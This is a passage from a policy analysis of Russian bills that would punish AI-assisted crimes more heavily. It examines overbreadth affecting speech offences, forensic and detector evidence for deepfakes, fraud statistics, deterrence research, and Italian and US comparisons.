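The two drug buyers, the student and the bicycle seller are all criminals, so the assurance does not protect them, and "criminal use" can cover correcting spelling as well as cloning a voice. If deputies mean only uses that made the crime worse, they could write that into the bill.

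### Slander, satire and "false information" about the army

Overbreadth matters more where people disagree about whether the underlying act should be a crime. Since 2022 the Criminal Code has punished spreading "knowingly false information" about the Russian armed forces, with up to five years in prison for the basic offence, and repeated "discrediting" of the army. Prosecutors have used these articles against people who posted about Russian attacks on Ukrainian civilians.

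Digital-rights specialists had already warned about the direction of Russian internet law in 2025. They criticized a law passed that July that fines people for deliberately searching for "extremist" material. Sarkis Darbinyan, co-founder of the advocacy group Roskomsvoboda, called it "the beginning of a transition to a model of criminalizing content consumption" in TechRadar's *A new chapter in repressive Internet regulation in Russia*. The media lawyer Galina Arapova put the fines at 3,000 to 5,000 rubles ($38 to $54) in the International Bar Association's *Russia steps up crackdown on digital freedoms*. She thought the law aimed to punish people severely for reading independent media, or at least make them afraid to search.

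These comments concern administrative fines, to which Article 63 does not apply, and neither lawyer was discussing the AI proposals, so their argument applies here only in part. People who fear an unpredictable penalty may give up lawful activity too, and a vague entry in Article 63 could deter them from posting lawful content.

A case reported by OVD-Info (2025), a group that monitors political prosecutions, shows how broadly courts can interpret technical facts. A court convicted Sorokin, a St Petersburg man, over 13 posts on the social network VKontakte, on charges that included "fake news" about the army and justifying terrorism. Prosecutors had already had his page blocked, so nobody inside Russia could open it normally, and he said he used it to save posts to reread. The court still held that he was publishing to an unlimited number of people, because readers could reach the page from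 abroad or through a VPN.

In that case, other people's possible use of a VPN helped to establish the offence itself and was not an aggravating circumstance. But a court willing to reason like that could easily find that a blogger had used "information and communication technologies".

The Investigative Committee draft would have its greatest effect on this kind of charge. Unlike online slander, the article on false information about the army has no separate, higher penalty range for using the internet, so the rule against double counting would probably not block the new aggravating circumstance. If there are no other aggravating circumstances, a first offender who writes a post on a phone, without AI, and then actively helps the investigation can now receive at most three years and four months for the basic offence. Under the draft, the maximum would be five years.

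#### The best reply to the free-speech objection

Supporters of the bills can answer that critics are blaming the wrong provision. If a post about the army should not be a crime, the remedy is to repeal the article that makes it one, because leaving AI out of Article 63 would not acquit anybody.

Prison terms in political cases have risen steeply without any rule on AI. Поддержка политзаключенных. Мемориал (2026), a project that supports political prisoners, calculated the average term in cases it considers politically motivated. It was seven years for sentences passed in 2023, eight years and seven months in 2024, ten years and ten months in 2025, and eleven years in 2026 up to the end of May. The cases include much more than speech offences, so the averages are a poor guide to the typical sentence for a post. Parliament has also toughened speech offences directly. Лопашенко explains that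 a 2025 law made discrediting the army for payment a crime on the first offence. Previously, it was a crime only if the person had been penalised for something similar within the past year.

Some forgeries are also hard to call "speech". The Moscow news site m24.ru reported that a fake video in July 2026 showed the head of the Udmurtia region talking about damage to an oil depot, and that regional officials confirmed it was made with neural networks. People who believe a video like that may flee or stop going to work. Criticising the governor under one's own name is not comparable, and a rule limited to forged material would not apply to it.

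Courts sometimes read speech offences narrowly. Лопашенко describes the case of Liliya Rogova, whom a court fined 600,000 rubles for online slander after she emailed false accusations about two local officials to state bodies and political parties. On 4 December 2025, the Constitutional Court held that sending an electronic complaint to an authority through the channels the law provides is not public dissemination and must not lead to heavier liability. It ordered the lower courts to review her case.

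The reply holds for the LDPR bill, except on satire, because the bill doesn't cover someone who writes a text or posts a genuine video. It doesn't hold for the Investigative Committee draft, which would add to the sentence for an ordinary post. There is also little need for a new rule to punish forged videos about the army, since the existing article already carries a sentence of five to ten years for anyone who artificially creates evidence for the accusation.

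### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Russian criminal procedure requires the prosecution to prove aggravating circumstances as well as guilt. A court cannot base a conviction on assumptions, and must resolve doubts that remain in the accused's favour. For a crime with a deepfake, the prosecutor would in principle have three things to establish:

- The material is synthetic or altered. The son never made the call, or the manager never spoke the sentence.
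- AI produced it, as opposed to an impressionist or a person with editing software.
- The accused knew. A courier who forwards a voice message without suspecting anything has not chosen to use a deepfake.

The proposals differ in how much of this prosecutors would have to prove. The Interior Ministry's plan would require proof that AI was used, because the use of AI would raise the penalty. If the LDPR text includes "other technical means", a prosecutor could prove that a recording was forged on a computer without proving that the program used AI. The 2024 bill requires neither forgery nor AI, only the use of somebody's image, voice or biometric data. Under the Investigative Committee draft, a telephone bill might be enough evidence.

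The draft's broad wording, which makes it unfair to the student, also makes it easy to apply. Sheikin was right to ask the authorities to decide how they would confirm that AI was used and that its use was linked to the crime. His own conditions would require prosecutors to prove a fourth thing, that AI increased the scale of the crime or the harm it caused.

Much of the evidence would come from sources other than the recording. In the case of the pensioner and the cloned voice, there may be no recording, because few people record a call from their son. Her account would show that the voice convinced her, but she couldn't know whether it came from a program or a skilled mimic. Investigators would learn more from the caller's computer, which might contain voice-cloning software, samples of the son's speech, records of payments to an AI service or messages about the plan. Such evidence would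 do much to prove all three points, including knowledge, which is hard to establish by analysing the sound.

For the polished letter, too, a saved chatbot conversation shows who asked for what. Software for detecting AI-written text is a poor substitute. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven such programs on 91 human-written essays from an English test. On average, the programs wrongly attributed 61% of the essays to AI. Newer programs may do better, but a writer's plain or slightly foreign style is weak evidence of a crime.

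### How Russian examiners study a recording

If there is a recording, the investigator can order a forensic examination. The order names the expert or laboratory and lists the questions and the material supplied. The main state laboratories belong to the Justice Ministry, the Interior Ministry and the Investigative Committee. The accused may read the order, object to the expert and ask for questions to be added. The expert then gives a written conclusion that describes the methods used, and can be prosecuted for knowingly giving a false one.

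Several kinds of examination could apply to one deepfake. In a phonoscopic examination, specialists transcribe the speech, compare voices by ear and by instrument, and look for signs of editing in the audio. Video specialists look for breaks and inconsistencies in the picture, and a portrait examination compares faces. A computer examination covers the file, its history and the device that held it.

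Examiners developed many of these methods to establish whose voice is on a recording and whether someone edited it. A cloned voice complicates the first question because a clone is made to resemble the person. An expert who compares it with the son's real voice and reports a close match has described the recording accurately, but an investigator who asked only about identity might conclude that the son made the call. The investigator therefore has to ask separately, in the order for the examination, whether the speech is synthetic.

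The expert can reach a definite or a probable conclusion, or report that the material does not allow an answer, which is a real possibility with a short or noisy clip. Judges do not have to accept the expert's findings, because no evidence has predetermined force in a Russian court. They can order a further examination if the first is incomplete, or a repeat one by a different expert if it is doubtful. The defence can bring in its own specialist, though the state laboratories have the originals and usually better equipment.

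Signs of AI processing also do not prove a forgery. The neighbour's photo was genuine, although her phone had sharpened it. Alexander Bastrykin told Interfax that investigators themselves use AI to improve the quality of digitally recorded traces of crimes. An expert who received only the improved copy might find signs of AI in a genuine recording, so the laboratory needs the original and a record of every change.

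### How accurate the detectors are

Software can help an examiner by estimating the probability that a file is synthetic. Developers usually report excellent results, but often from tests on fakes made in a laboratory with known tools. Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on more realistic material in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025). They gathered genuine and fake material that had circulated in 2024, including 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

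The researchers measured performance partly by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. A drop that large would bring a nearly perfect detector close to guessing.

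Commercial detectors did better, and the best correctly classified about 78% of the videos, 82% of the images and 89% of the audio. Open-source models also improved after the researchers trained them further on part of the new material. Neither group matched human forensic analysts, which is a reason to treat a detector as one of an expert's tools.

Both the fakes and the detectors have changed since 2024, so these percentages do not measure the performance of any product on sale in December 2026. The gap between laboratory results and results on material from the internet is the more durable finding. A Russian court would want to know how a tool performed on recordings like the one in the case, such as Russian speech over a telephone line.

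A judge's own hearing is no more reliable. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), Kimberly Mai and colleagues played real and synthetic speech in English and Mandarin to 529 people, who spotted the fakes 73% of the time. These listeners knew that some clips were fake, which a frightened mother does not, and speech synthesis has improved considerably since.

### What an error rate would mean in a trial

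A detector that is right 78% of the time does not give a 78% probability that a flagged video is fake. The answer also depends on how likely a forgery was before anyone ran the test. Call that earlier probability *p*, the share of fakes that the tool flags *s*, and the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags *f*. After a flag, the probability that the recording is fake is:

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

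If the best video and audio tools in the benchmark each had the same error rate on fake and genuine items, *s* would be 0.78 and *f* 0.22 for video, and *s* would be 0.89 and *f* 0.11 for audio. The benchmark's accuracy figures do not guarantee this even split, but it is good enough for illustration.

| Probability of a fake on the other evidence | After a flag from the video tool | After a flag from the audio tool |
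|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 47% |
| 50% | 78% | 89% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

The bottom row might describe a case in which police have found cloning software on the caller's laptop and evidence shows that the son was elsewhere. That case is already strong, and the detector adds a little to it. In the top row, nothing besides the detector suggests a forgery, and the recording is still slightly more likely to be genuine even after the detector flags it. Russian law sets no numerical threshold for proof, but a court could hardly call either figure in that row free of doubt. A second detector would help less if it was trained on similar material, because both might make the same mistake.

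Bastrykin's own view of AI supports the same conclusion. He told Interfax that AI is very likely to make errors in legal work that needs deep analysis, and that it is plainly too early to use it for considered decisions. Deciding whether to add years to a sentence surely falls into that category.

How much harm a mistake does depends on the crime. If the prosecutor in the pensioner's case fails to prove that AI made the voice, the caller is still guilty of ordinary fraud, and the court leaves out the extra punishment. If a detector wrongly flags the voice as AI-made, the caller may lose the two-thirds cap or face the higher range. That is unjust, but no innocent person is convicted.

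In a slander case, the whole offence can rest on whether a recording was forged. Suppose someone posts a genuine recording of an official asking for a bribe, and the official calls it a deepfake. If a detector wrongly flagged the recording as AI-generated, that result would support the claims that it is false, that the person who posted it knew this, and that the heavier penalty for using AI applies. In Udmurtia, the regional authorities themselves announced that a video of their leader was fake. They were very probably right, but a court trying the person who posted such a video would need evidence from someone with no stake in the finding. The original file and the phone that recorded it would be stronger evidence than a detector's score, but a person who received the recording from an anonymous source may have neither.

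## How common these crimes are and whether longer sentences reduce them

Police registered almost a third fewer crimes involving information technology in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, and the sum stolen through banks fell in each of the four quarters to September 2026. Supporters of heavier sentences present AI crime as a growing danger. These figures don't show whether it is, because they don't separate crimes committed with AI from the rest, and deepfake fraud could be growing even if the total is falling.

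### Crimes registered by the police

The Interior Ministry counted 252,900 registered crimes involving information technology or targeting computer data in the first half of 2026, 31.9% fewer than a year earlier, according to Попов (2026), in *За полгода в РФ зарегистрировано наименьшее с начала СВО число IT-преступлений*. ComNews' *МВД сообщило о снижении числа IT-преступлений за девять месяцев* (2026) gives a decline of 31.5% for January to September, with remote fraud down 28.9% and remote theft down 19.5%. The decline began in 2025, when IT crime fell by 11.8% and remote fraud by 9% (TASS, 2026).

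According to the headline of Попов's article, the half-year total is the lowest since the start of the war in Ukraine, but the article gives a lower total, 249,000, for the first half of 2022. Online drug offences fell by 62.2%, to 24,100, which accounts for about a third of the overall drop. Theft and fraud fell by 25.6%, to 170,000, which accounts for about half. Measures against phone fraud are unlikely to explain the fall in drug offences.

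A general fall in crime doesn't explain the trend either. The ministry puts IT crime at 32.1% of all registered crime, down from 39.5% a year before, which implies that all other crime fell by only about 6%. For January to October, prosecutors in the Moscow region reported a 30.8% fall in IT crime and an 11.3% rise in thefts of every kind (Агентство «Москва»'s *Число киберпреступлений в Подмосковье с начала года снизилось на 30,8%* (2026)). The prosecutors' figures are not independent confirmation, because police and prosecutors draw on the same registration records, for which the Prosecutor General's Office is responsible nationally.

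The category is wide enough to include both a student who advertised a phone he did not own and a gang that breaks into a bank. It also leaves out crimes that victims never reported to the police. In survey data analysed by the Higher School of Economics' statistics institute, 52% of Russian internet users had encountered a cyber threat in 2025, 17.5 percentage points more than five years earlier. Not every threat is a crime, but there is no sign in the survey that the internet became safer as police figures improved.

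### Money stolen through banks

The Bank of Russia uses banks' reports to count transfers made without the customer's voluntary consent. These include transfers that victims were deceived into making themselves, so the pensioner who sent 200,000 rubles to her "son" would be counted if she told her bank.

| Quarter | Number of thefts | Sum stolen, billion rubles |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 460,100 | 8.2 |
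| October–December 2025 | 541,200 | 7.94 |
| January–March 2026 | 495,800 | 7.40 |
| April–June 2026 | 458,700 | 7.35 |
| July–September 2026 | 477,400 | 7.25 |

The first row comes from the Bank of Russia's *Banks prevent theft of ₽3.5 trillion in 2025 Q3* (2025), and the next three come from the bank's quarterly statistics. The last theft count comes from Калинина's *Мошенники похитили у россиян 7,2 млрд руб. за квартал* (2026).

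The sum stolen in the third quarter of 2026 was 11.3% lower than in the same quarter of 2025, but the number of thefts was about 4% higher, partly because reporting had changed. From October 2025 large banks had to let customers report fraud in their mobile apps, and some had done so earlier. According to the Bank of Russia's *Review of Authorised Frauds*, many people who used the new function had lost small sums and had never complained to a bank or the police before. The sum stolen is therefore a better guide to the trend than the number of thefts, but how it changed depends on the period compared. Losses were lower in early 2025, and customers lost about 21.4 billion rubles in the first nine months of that year, based on the Bank of Russia's annual total, against 22 billion in the same months of 2026.

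Companies accounted for the recent fall in losses, Коммерсантъ reported, while private customers lost 6.56 billion rubles in the third quarter of 2026, 0.6% more than in the second. Banks refunded 7.2% of the sum stolen that quarter, according to Коммерсантъ's *Банки вернули жертвам мошенников более 520 млн рублей за III квартал* (2026).

Banks recorded about 954,000 thefts in the first half of 2026, more than five times the 170,000 online thefts and frauds in the police figures. The two counts use different units, since one fraud can involve several transfers, but many of these victims probably never filed a police report. The bank figures are likely to miss thefts of cash that victims kept at home and handed to a courier.

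### How many of these crimes involve deepfakes or AI

Danil Filippov, deputy head of the Interior Ministry's investigative department, gave the only official number for deepfake fraud. He told the St Petersburg legal forum in June 2026 that 4,000 people had fallen victim to it since the start of the year. He called real-time deepfakes the most dangerous tool fraudsters have but said the technology was not yet widespread, Российская газета reported.

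If each victim corresponds to one registered crime, 4,000 in five months is about 3% of online thefts and frauds. The true share could be higher, because some victims never learn that the voice was synthetic, or lower, because others may blame a deepfake when the caller was a good mimic. Press reports of Filippov's remarks do not explain how investigators told the difference.

RIA Novosti also quoted him as saying that losses totaled 21 billion rubles, apparently for the same victims. That would be an average of more than five million rubles per victim, and more than the 14.75 billion that banks recorded for thefts of every kind in six months. The 21 billion very probably covers a much wider group of crimes.

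Security companies give more dramatic estimates, but they count different things and usually sell protection against what they count:

- **Spikatel** found that attacks on the financial sector rose by 28% in January–April 2026 compared with a year earlier, and that attackers used AI tools in about 16% of cases, according to www1.ru's *AI Goes Dark Side* (2026). An attack may fail, and the tool may only have written a phishing letter.
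- **VisionLabs** identified 84 unique deepfakes in Russia in 2024, 627 in 2025 and about 900 by September 2026. Its director told Izvestia that offenders reuse each one, which produces tens of thousands of attacks a year, Вести.Ru reported. Better detection would also raise these numbers.

The 16% is a share of attacks on financial firms and the 3% is a rough share of crimes with a victim, so the two figures are compatible. They suggest that AI is used in crime often enough to deserve lawmakers' attention, but that most online fraud in Russia still doesn't involve deepfakes.

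### Why there are so few convictions

There is no confirmed Russian conviction in which a deepfake or another AI tool was central to the crime and both the charge and the sentence are known. This fits the Supreme Court's remark that such cases are few, though the reported part of its opinion gives no number.

Court statistics don't show how many of these crimes involve AI. The Judicial Department at the Supreme Court publishes convictions by article and part of the Criminal Code, and no part of the fraud article mentions AI. Fraud using a cloned voice is therefore counted together with fraud such as selling a fake concert ticket. Adding the use of deepfakes as a feature of particular offences would also allow these crimes to be counted separately.

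There can be four thousand victims and only a handful of convictions because cases drop out of the count at each stage. Some victims tell only their bank. Others go to the police, who may find nobody or catch only a courier who knows nothing about the faked voice. Even if the police catch the caller, prosecutors have no reason to prove that he used AI, because doing so is difficult and would not change the charge under present law. The judgment may then describe the deception only as "a call from a supposed relative".

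One trial can also cover dozens of victims, and a fraud from spring 2026 may not reach a verdict until 2027. So the small number of cases is weak evidence that deepfake fraud is rare, and better evidence that investigators seldom catch the people who commit it.

### What research has found about longer sentences

A person deciding whether to commit a crime can consider both the chance of punishment and its severity. In the simplest economic model, he multiplies the chance of prison, *p*, by the length of the sentence, *S*, to get the expected punishment, *pS*.

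Suppose the man who called the pensioner had a 2% chance, a number invented for illustration, of going to prison for five years. His expected punishment would be 1.2 months in prison. Raising the sentence to six years, the maximum in the 2024 bill, would increase that to 1.4 months. Raising the chance of prison to 4% instead would increase it to 2.4 months. Where few offenders are caught, a small improvement in detection can therefore raise the expected punishment more than adding a year to the sentence.

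In the model, doubling the chance of being caught has the same effect as doubling the punishment. But research suggests that offenders respond much more to the chance of being caught. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence, including studies of sentencing reforms and changes in policing. He found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost, and much more consistent evidence that a higher risk of arrest deters crime. *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), a review by the economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary that concentrated on about twenty years of economic research, found considerable evidence that crime responds to police numbers and job opportunities, but far less that it responds to the severity of punishment.

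Prison also does little to deter former prisoners from reoffending. Damon Petrich and colleagues pooled 116 studies in *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending* (2021) and found that custody had no effect on reoffending or slightly increased it, compared with punishments such as probation.

Some studies find that the threat of a longer sentence deters crime. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, 2007) examined a Californian law under which people with two serious convictions faced 25 years to life for a third. It compared them with people who had been tried for two such offences but convicted of only one, and found that the threat reduced felony arrests in the first group by 17–20%. *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Francesco Drago and colleagues, 2009) examined an Italian pardon that released prisoners early but added the unserved time to any new sentence. Each extra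 month of unserved time made a former prisoner about 1.3% less likely to reoffend.

In both cases the threat was large or very specific, and the people it applied to had good reason to know about it. A first-time phone fraudster is unlikely to know what Article 63 contains, let alone how a new entry would affect a cap on his sentence.

Most of this research concerns street crime in Western countries. *Booting the Booters* (2019), by Ben Collier and colleagues, covers a closer case, websites that sell attacks designed to knock other sites offline. It compares five years of attack data with the dates of police actions. Widely publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Closing individual services reduced attacks briefly, and an FBI operation in December 2018 that combined closures with arrests cut them by about a third for at least ten weeks. This market differs from phone fraud, but its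 offenders also work at a distance and rarely expect arrest.

### Callers abroad and helpers in Russia

For a caller outside Russia, the chance of a Russian prison sentence is close to zero, so making the sentence longer would have almost no effect. Попов reported that Igor Zubov, a deputy interior minister, said the first fraudulent call centres appeared in Ukraine and often held their workers in conditions close to slavery. This is a wartime claim by one side about the other, but if it is accurate, longer sentences would be even less useful, because people who cannot leave a call centre cannot be deterred from working there.

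Supporters of heavier sentences can reasonably reply that imprisoning fraudsters can prevent them from robbing pensioners, even if the sentence deters no one else. This effect, called incapacitation, is strongest for people with rare skills, such as an organiser who runs the software and the money, and weak for callers, whom a gang can replace within days. Some inmates in Russian prisons have also made scam calls from inside, and a 2021 law allows the prison service to have their phone numbers blocked.

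The other reply is that a foreign call centre needs people inside Russia to collect the cash, lend a bank card, supply SIM cards or look after the equipment that makes a foreign call look local. Russian police can reach all of them, and many are young people earning a little money who might well be frightened off. This is a good argument for penalties aimed at what they do, but a weaker one for a rule about deepfakes, which would not apply to a courier who didn't know about the cloned voice.

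Supporters can argue that deepfake fraudsters deserve longer sentences without claiming that those sentences will reduce fraud. The Criminal Code lists restoring social justice as a purpose of punishment alongside preventing crime, and someone who imitates a woman's son to take her savings may deserve more punishment than an ordinary fraudster.

### Prevention measures in 2025 and 2026

While the AI bills were pending, parliament passed a series of laws that make fraud harder. The first package, Antifraud 1.0, became law in April 2025 and created a state system through which banks, phone companies and online platforms automatically exchange data about suspicious transactions and numbers. Российская газета's *Количество киберпреступлений в России снизилось на 120 тысяч* (2026) reported that all the largest companies in these fields had joined by July 2026.

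Some of the other measures target particular steps in a scam. The Bank of Russia describes a scam that was spreading in 2025, in which a caller pretends to confirm a flower or food delivery and asks for the code in a text message. Once the victim reads it out, the call drops and a recorded voice warns that it was a fraud. The victim then gets a message reporting an attempt to take out a loan in their name and giving a phone number, which accomplices answer. Gosuslugi, the state services portal, now holds back its text codes while the recipient is on the phone, which would stop this scam at the first step if the code came from the portal.

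Other rules slow down access to money that a victim might hand to a scammer. Since September 2025, banks have had to check for signs of fraud before dispensing cash from an ATM, and borrowers have had to wait before receiving larger consumer loans. A delay gives a frightened parent time to call their son, however convincing the cloned voice was.

Several laws took effect just before or after the August bill reached the Duma:

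- **6 August 2026:** selling a SIM card to a foreigner without recording the identifier of the phone it will be used in, or with knowingly false details in the contract, became a crime. The penalty is a fine of up to 500,000 rubles or up to a year in prison, according to the Duma's news service.
- **August 2026:** the maximum for collecting or spreading private information, or violating the secrecy of correspondence, rose to four years where the offender acted for gain, as the Duma's news service reported. Stolen personal details help a caller sound convincing.
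- **September 2026:** charities gained a way to verify their social media pages through Gosuslugi, so that donors can recognise copies. A single register of payment cards also began work. It is meant to expose "droppers", people whose cards fraudsters use to move or cash stolen money (the Duma's news service).

These last measures are too new to have a measured effect. There are some numbers for the earlier ones, of uneven value:

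| Measure | Reported result | What the number can show |
|---|---|---|
| Checks and delays on loans | Credit fraud down 40% | A large fall in the type of fraud the rules target |
| Sharing fraudsters' phone numbers with banks (a 2025 pilot) | More than 100 million rubles in suspicious transfers suspended | Sums stopped, some of which may have been legitimate |
| Right to refuse mass calls | Used more than 340,000 times | Demand for the service only |
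| Viewing and blocking phone numbers in one's name | Used more than 200 million times | Demand for the service only |
| Banks' duty to refund transfers to accounts already on a fraud list | 3.16 million rubles paid in 2025 | Very few victims recover money this way |

The 40% figure comes from Elvira Nabiullina, head of the central bank. Бизнес журнал's *Credit Fraud Falls by 40%* (2026) quoted her in February. The figure is the most persuasive of the five because it concerns the kind of crime the rules were designed to stop.

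The broader effect of anti-fraud measures is harder to assess. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko credited them with the 12% fall in IT crime in 2025 and a 7% fall in the average loss, TASS reported. He also cited a poll in which half of Russians had noticed fewer fraudulent calls. But the total stolen through banks rose by 6.4% in 2025, to 29.3 billion rubles, according to the Bank of Russia's *Measures to counter cyber fraud* (2026). The average loss can fall simply because more people report small thefts.

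The banks' figures for prevented fraud are also hard to accept as stated. Banks reported blocking 17.5 million attempts worth almost 1.9 trillion rubles in the second quarter of 2026 (Bank of Russia's *Countering fraudulent transfers* (2026)). That is more than 250 times the sum that thieves took. Repeated attempts on the same account probably explain part of the difference.

ComNews named the combination of anti-fraud measures as the main reason for the decline in IT crime in early 2026. The timing fits, but in August 2025 the authorities also began restricting voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, which fraudsters had used heavily, and mobile internet shutdowns became common in many regions. Harsher criminal law could also have contributed, since Parliament made it a crime to trade in payment cards and SIM cards, and the VPN entry in Article 63 took effect. No published study separates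 the effects of these changes.

Police registered less fraud, and bank losses have fallen since late 2025, without any special penalty for using AI. Most of the measures against fraud work whether or not the caller used a deepfake, and whether he was in Moscow or abroad. For example, a bank can delay a suspicious loan without knowing who made the call or proving that the voice was synthetic.

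## How Italy, the United States and Ukraine have approached the same choice

Italian courts can already impose a heavier sentence for any crime if the offender used AI, under a law that parliament adopted in September 2025. The law also sets new penalty ranges for three specific offences and creates a separate deepfake offence. American and Ukrainian legislators have proposed changes to specific offences only, and no vote on either bill has been confirmed.

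### Italy's general rule

Law No. 132 of 23 September 2025 took effect on 10 October. According to its text in the official journal, the Gazzetta Ufficiale, committing any offence by means of AI systems is an aggravating circumstance, but only if at least one of these conditions is met:

- the systems were an "insidious means", because of their nature or the way the offender used them;
- their use obstructed public or private defence, meaning that it made it harder for the authorities or the victim to guard against the crime;
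- their use made the consequences of the crime worse.

Using a cloned voice to persuade a mother to pay for an accident her son never had would very probably count as insidious. The student who had a chatbot correct the spelling in his advertisement would probably meet none of the conditions. The last condition in Italy's law is close to Senator Sheikin's requirement that AI must have increased the scale or harm of a crime, though in Russia that requirement is so far only his opinion.

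Courts have considerable room to interpret the conditions. A prosecutor could call a scam letter insidious because a chatbot made it sound like it came from a real bank, and a defence lawyer could answer that fraudsters have always tried to write convincing letters. Giulio Vaccari, an Italian legal commentator, also criticised the new circumstance for overlapping with older ones, such as taking advantage of a victim's reduced ability to defend themselves. Since 2024, Italian law has also had a higher penalty range for fraud committed remotely with digital tools that help hide someone's identity, so the new rule may add less in phone fraud cases than it seems to.

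The law takes its definition of "AI system" from the European Union's AI Act. The definition covers automated systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It is broad enough to include some older software that few people would call intelligent. It should be fairly easy to apply to a commercial product that went through the AI Act's procedures, but harder for a program bought on a criminal forum.

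### Italy's named offences

For three offences, the law sets a new prison range whenever the offender used AI, whether or not AI made the crime worse.

| Offence | Ordinary prison term | Term with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering with someone's political rights, such as voting, by deception | 1–5 years | 2–6 years |
| Rigging the price of unlisted securities | 1–5 years | 2–7 years |
| Manipulating the market in listed securities | 2–12 years | 2–7 years |

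The last row almost certainly reflects a drafting mistake. Using AI to manipulate the stock market lowers the maximum prison term by five years, although it raises the maximum fine from €5 million to €6 million. Amending offences one at a time makes such mistakes more likely, because the drafters have to check every new range against the old one.

Italy's deepfake offence, Article 612-quater of the Criminal Code, carries one to five years in prison. It applies to anyone who causes unjust harm to a person by sharing, without that person's consent, images, videos or voices falsified or altered with AI that could be mistaken for genuine. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, explains that sending the material to a single third person can be enough, but that the prosecution must prove both intent and actual harm.

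The victim normally has to file a complaint. The authorities can act without one if the victim is incapable because of age or illness, if the target is a public authority attacked because of its functions, or if the case is connected with another crime that requires no complaint.

This offence handles some of the hard Russian cases well. It would not cover a comedian's video of a governor singing about potholes, because nobody would think the video was real. A man who shared a pornographic deepfake of a colleague could be prosecuted even if he never asked her for money. Russia's 2024 bill would not have raised the penalty for him. Before the new law, Italy's offence of distributing sexual images seems to have covered only genuine images of adults.

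The Italian provision fits the cloned-voice call less well. Its wording seems to assume that the person harmed is the one imitated without consent, but the caller imitated the son and the mother lost the money. An Italian prosecutor would probably charge fraud and rely on the general aggravating circumstance. "Unjust harm" is also vague, and having to prove it may make some cases harder. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to punish the sharing of sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm, without requiring proof that they did.

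#### Cases since October 2025

No confirmed ruling has applied either the general circumstance or the deepfake offence. The law is only fourteen months old, so the lack of confirmed rulings is weak evidence of how well it works. In June 2026 the Carabinieri, one of Italy's national police forces, reported a 31-year-old man for using AI to make and post a fake nude image of a young woman, according to Zazoom's *Spoglia una ragazza con l'intelligenza artificiale e posta la foto sui social* (2026). The new offence seems to fit the case, but the charge is unconfirmed.

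The law does not cover Italy's best-known deepfake trial, which concerns pornographic videos with Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's face that appeared online in 2020, before the law took effect. *Deepfake hot con il volto di Giorgia Meloni* (Caputo, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Sassari have asked for two months in prison and that the court should give its verdict in January 2027. The minimum for the new offence is one year, six times as long. A separate offence can therefore change a sentence far more than an aggravating circumstance would, at least where the older charge carried a light penalty.

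#### Developers and companies

Italy has also begun to address who is responsible when a crime involves a self-learning system, a question the law professor Ekaterina Torkunova raised in Moscow. The 2025 law authorised the government to create further offences by decree. In June 2026 the government sent parliament a draft decree that would punish people who design, train, produce, sell or professionally use high-risk AI systems and fail to take the necessary safety or supervision measures. The sentence would be one to five years if the failure put someone's life or safety in real danger, and two to eight years if it endangered the public or the state, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026).

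The draft would also make companies liable for deepfake offences, with fines of 200 to 700 units, or about €52,000 to €1.1 million at the usual value of a unit. The cabinet gave final approval, with some changes, on 4 August 2026, but the decree had not been published when Rinaldini wrote about it that September. None of the Russian criminal proposals has a comparable rule for companies.

### The American bill and its unchanged prison terms

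On 25 November 2025, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a bill to increase penalties for financial crimes committed with AI. Its findings mention callers who used AI in 2025 to imitate the voices of White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

The U.S. Congress's *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025) covers mail fraud, wire fraud (fraud by phone, internet or other electronic communication), bank fraud, money laundering and the impersonation of federal officials. The table compares its maximum penalties for crimes committed "with the assistance of artificial intelligence" with the ordinary federal maximums.

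| Offence | Maximum prison term now | With AI | Maximum fine now | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail or wire fraud | 20 years | 20 years | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Bank fraud | 30 years | 30 years | $1 million | $2 million |
| Money laundering, in most forms | 20 years | 20 years | $500,000 or twice the sum involved | $1 million or three times the sum involved |
| Impersonating a federal official | 3 years | 3 years | $250,000 | $1 million |

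Courts can already exceed some of these fines when the offender's gain or the victim's loss was large. Mail and wire fraud already carry up to 30 years in prison if they affect a bank or involve disaster relief. The bill would double the maximum fine in those cases to $2 million, whether or not AI was used.

The bill would therefore raise fines but not maximum prison terms, a distinction the press coverage obscured. *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2025), a news report on Lieu's website, described higher maximums for both. *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2025), another report there, gave 30 years for wire fraud committed with AI, but the bill's text gives 20.

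The US bill has no condition like Italy's. An American student who had a chatbot correct his online advertisement, then used it to sell a phone he did not own, would arguably have committed wire fraud with the assistance of AI. He would face a higher maximum fine but no additional prison time. The bill protects satire and parody clearly labelled as inauthentic, but only in its section on impersonating officials.

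The definition of AI comes from a 2020 law and refers to systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". Unlike the European definition, it does not mention content. A defence lawyer could therefore argue that it does not cover a program that only generates a voice. A court would probably disagree, because generative models work by prediction.

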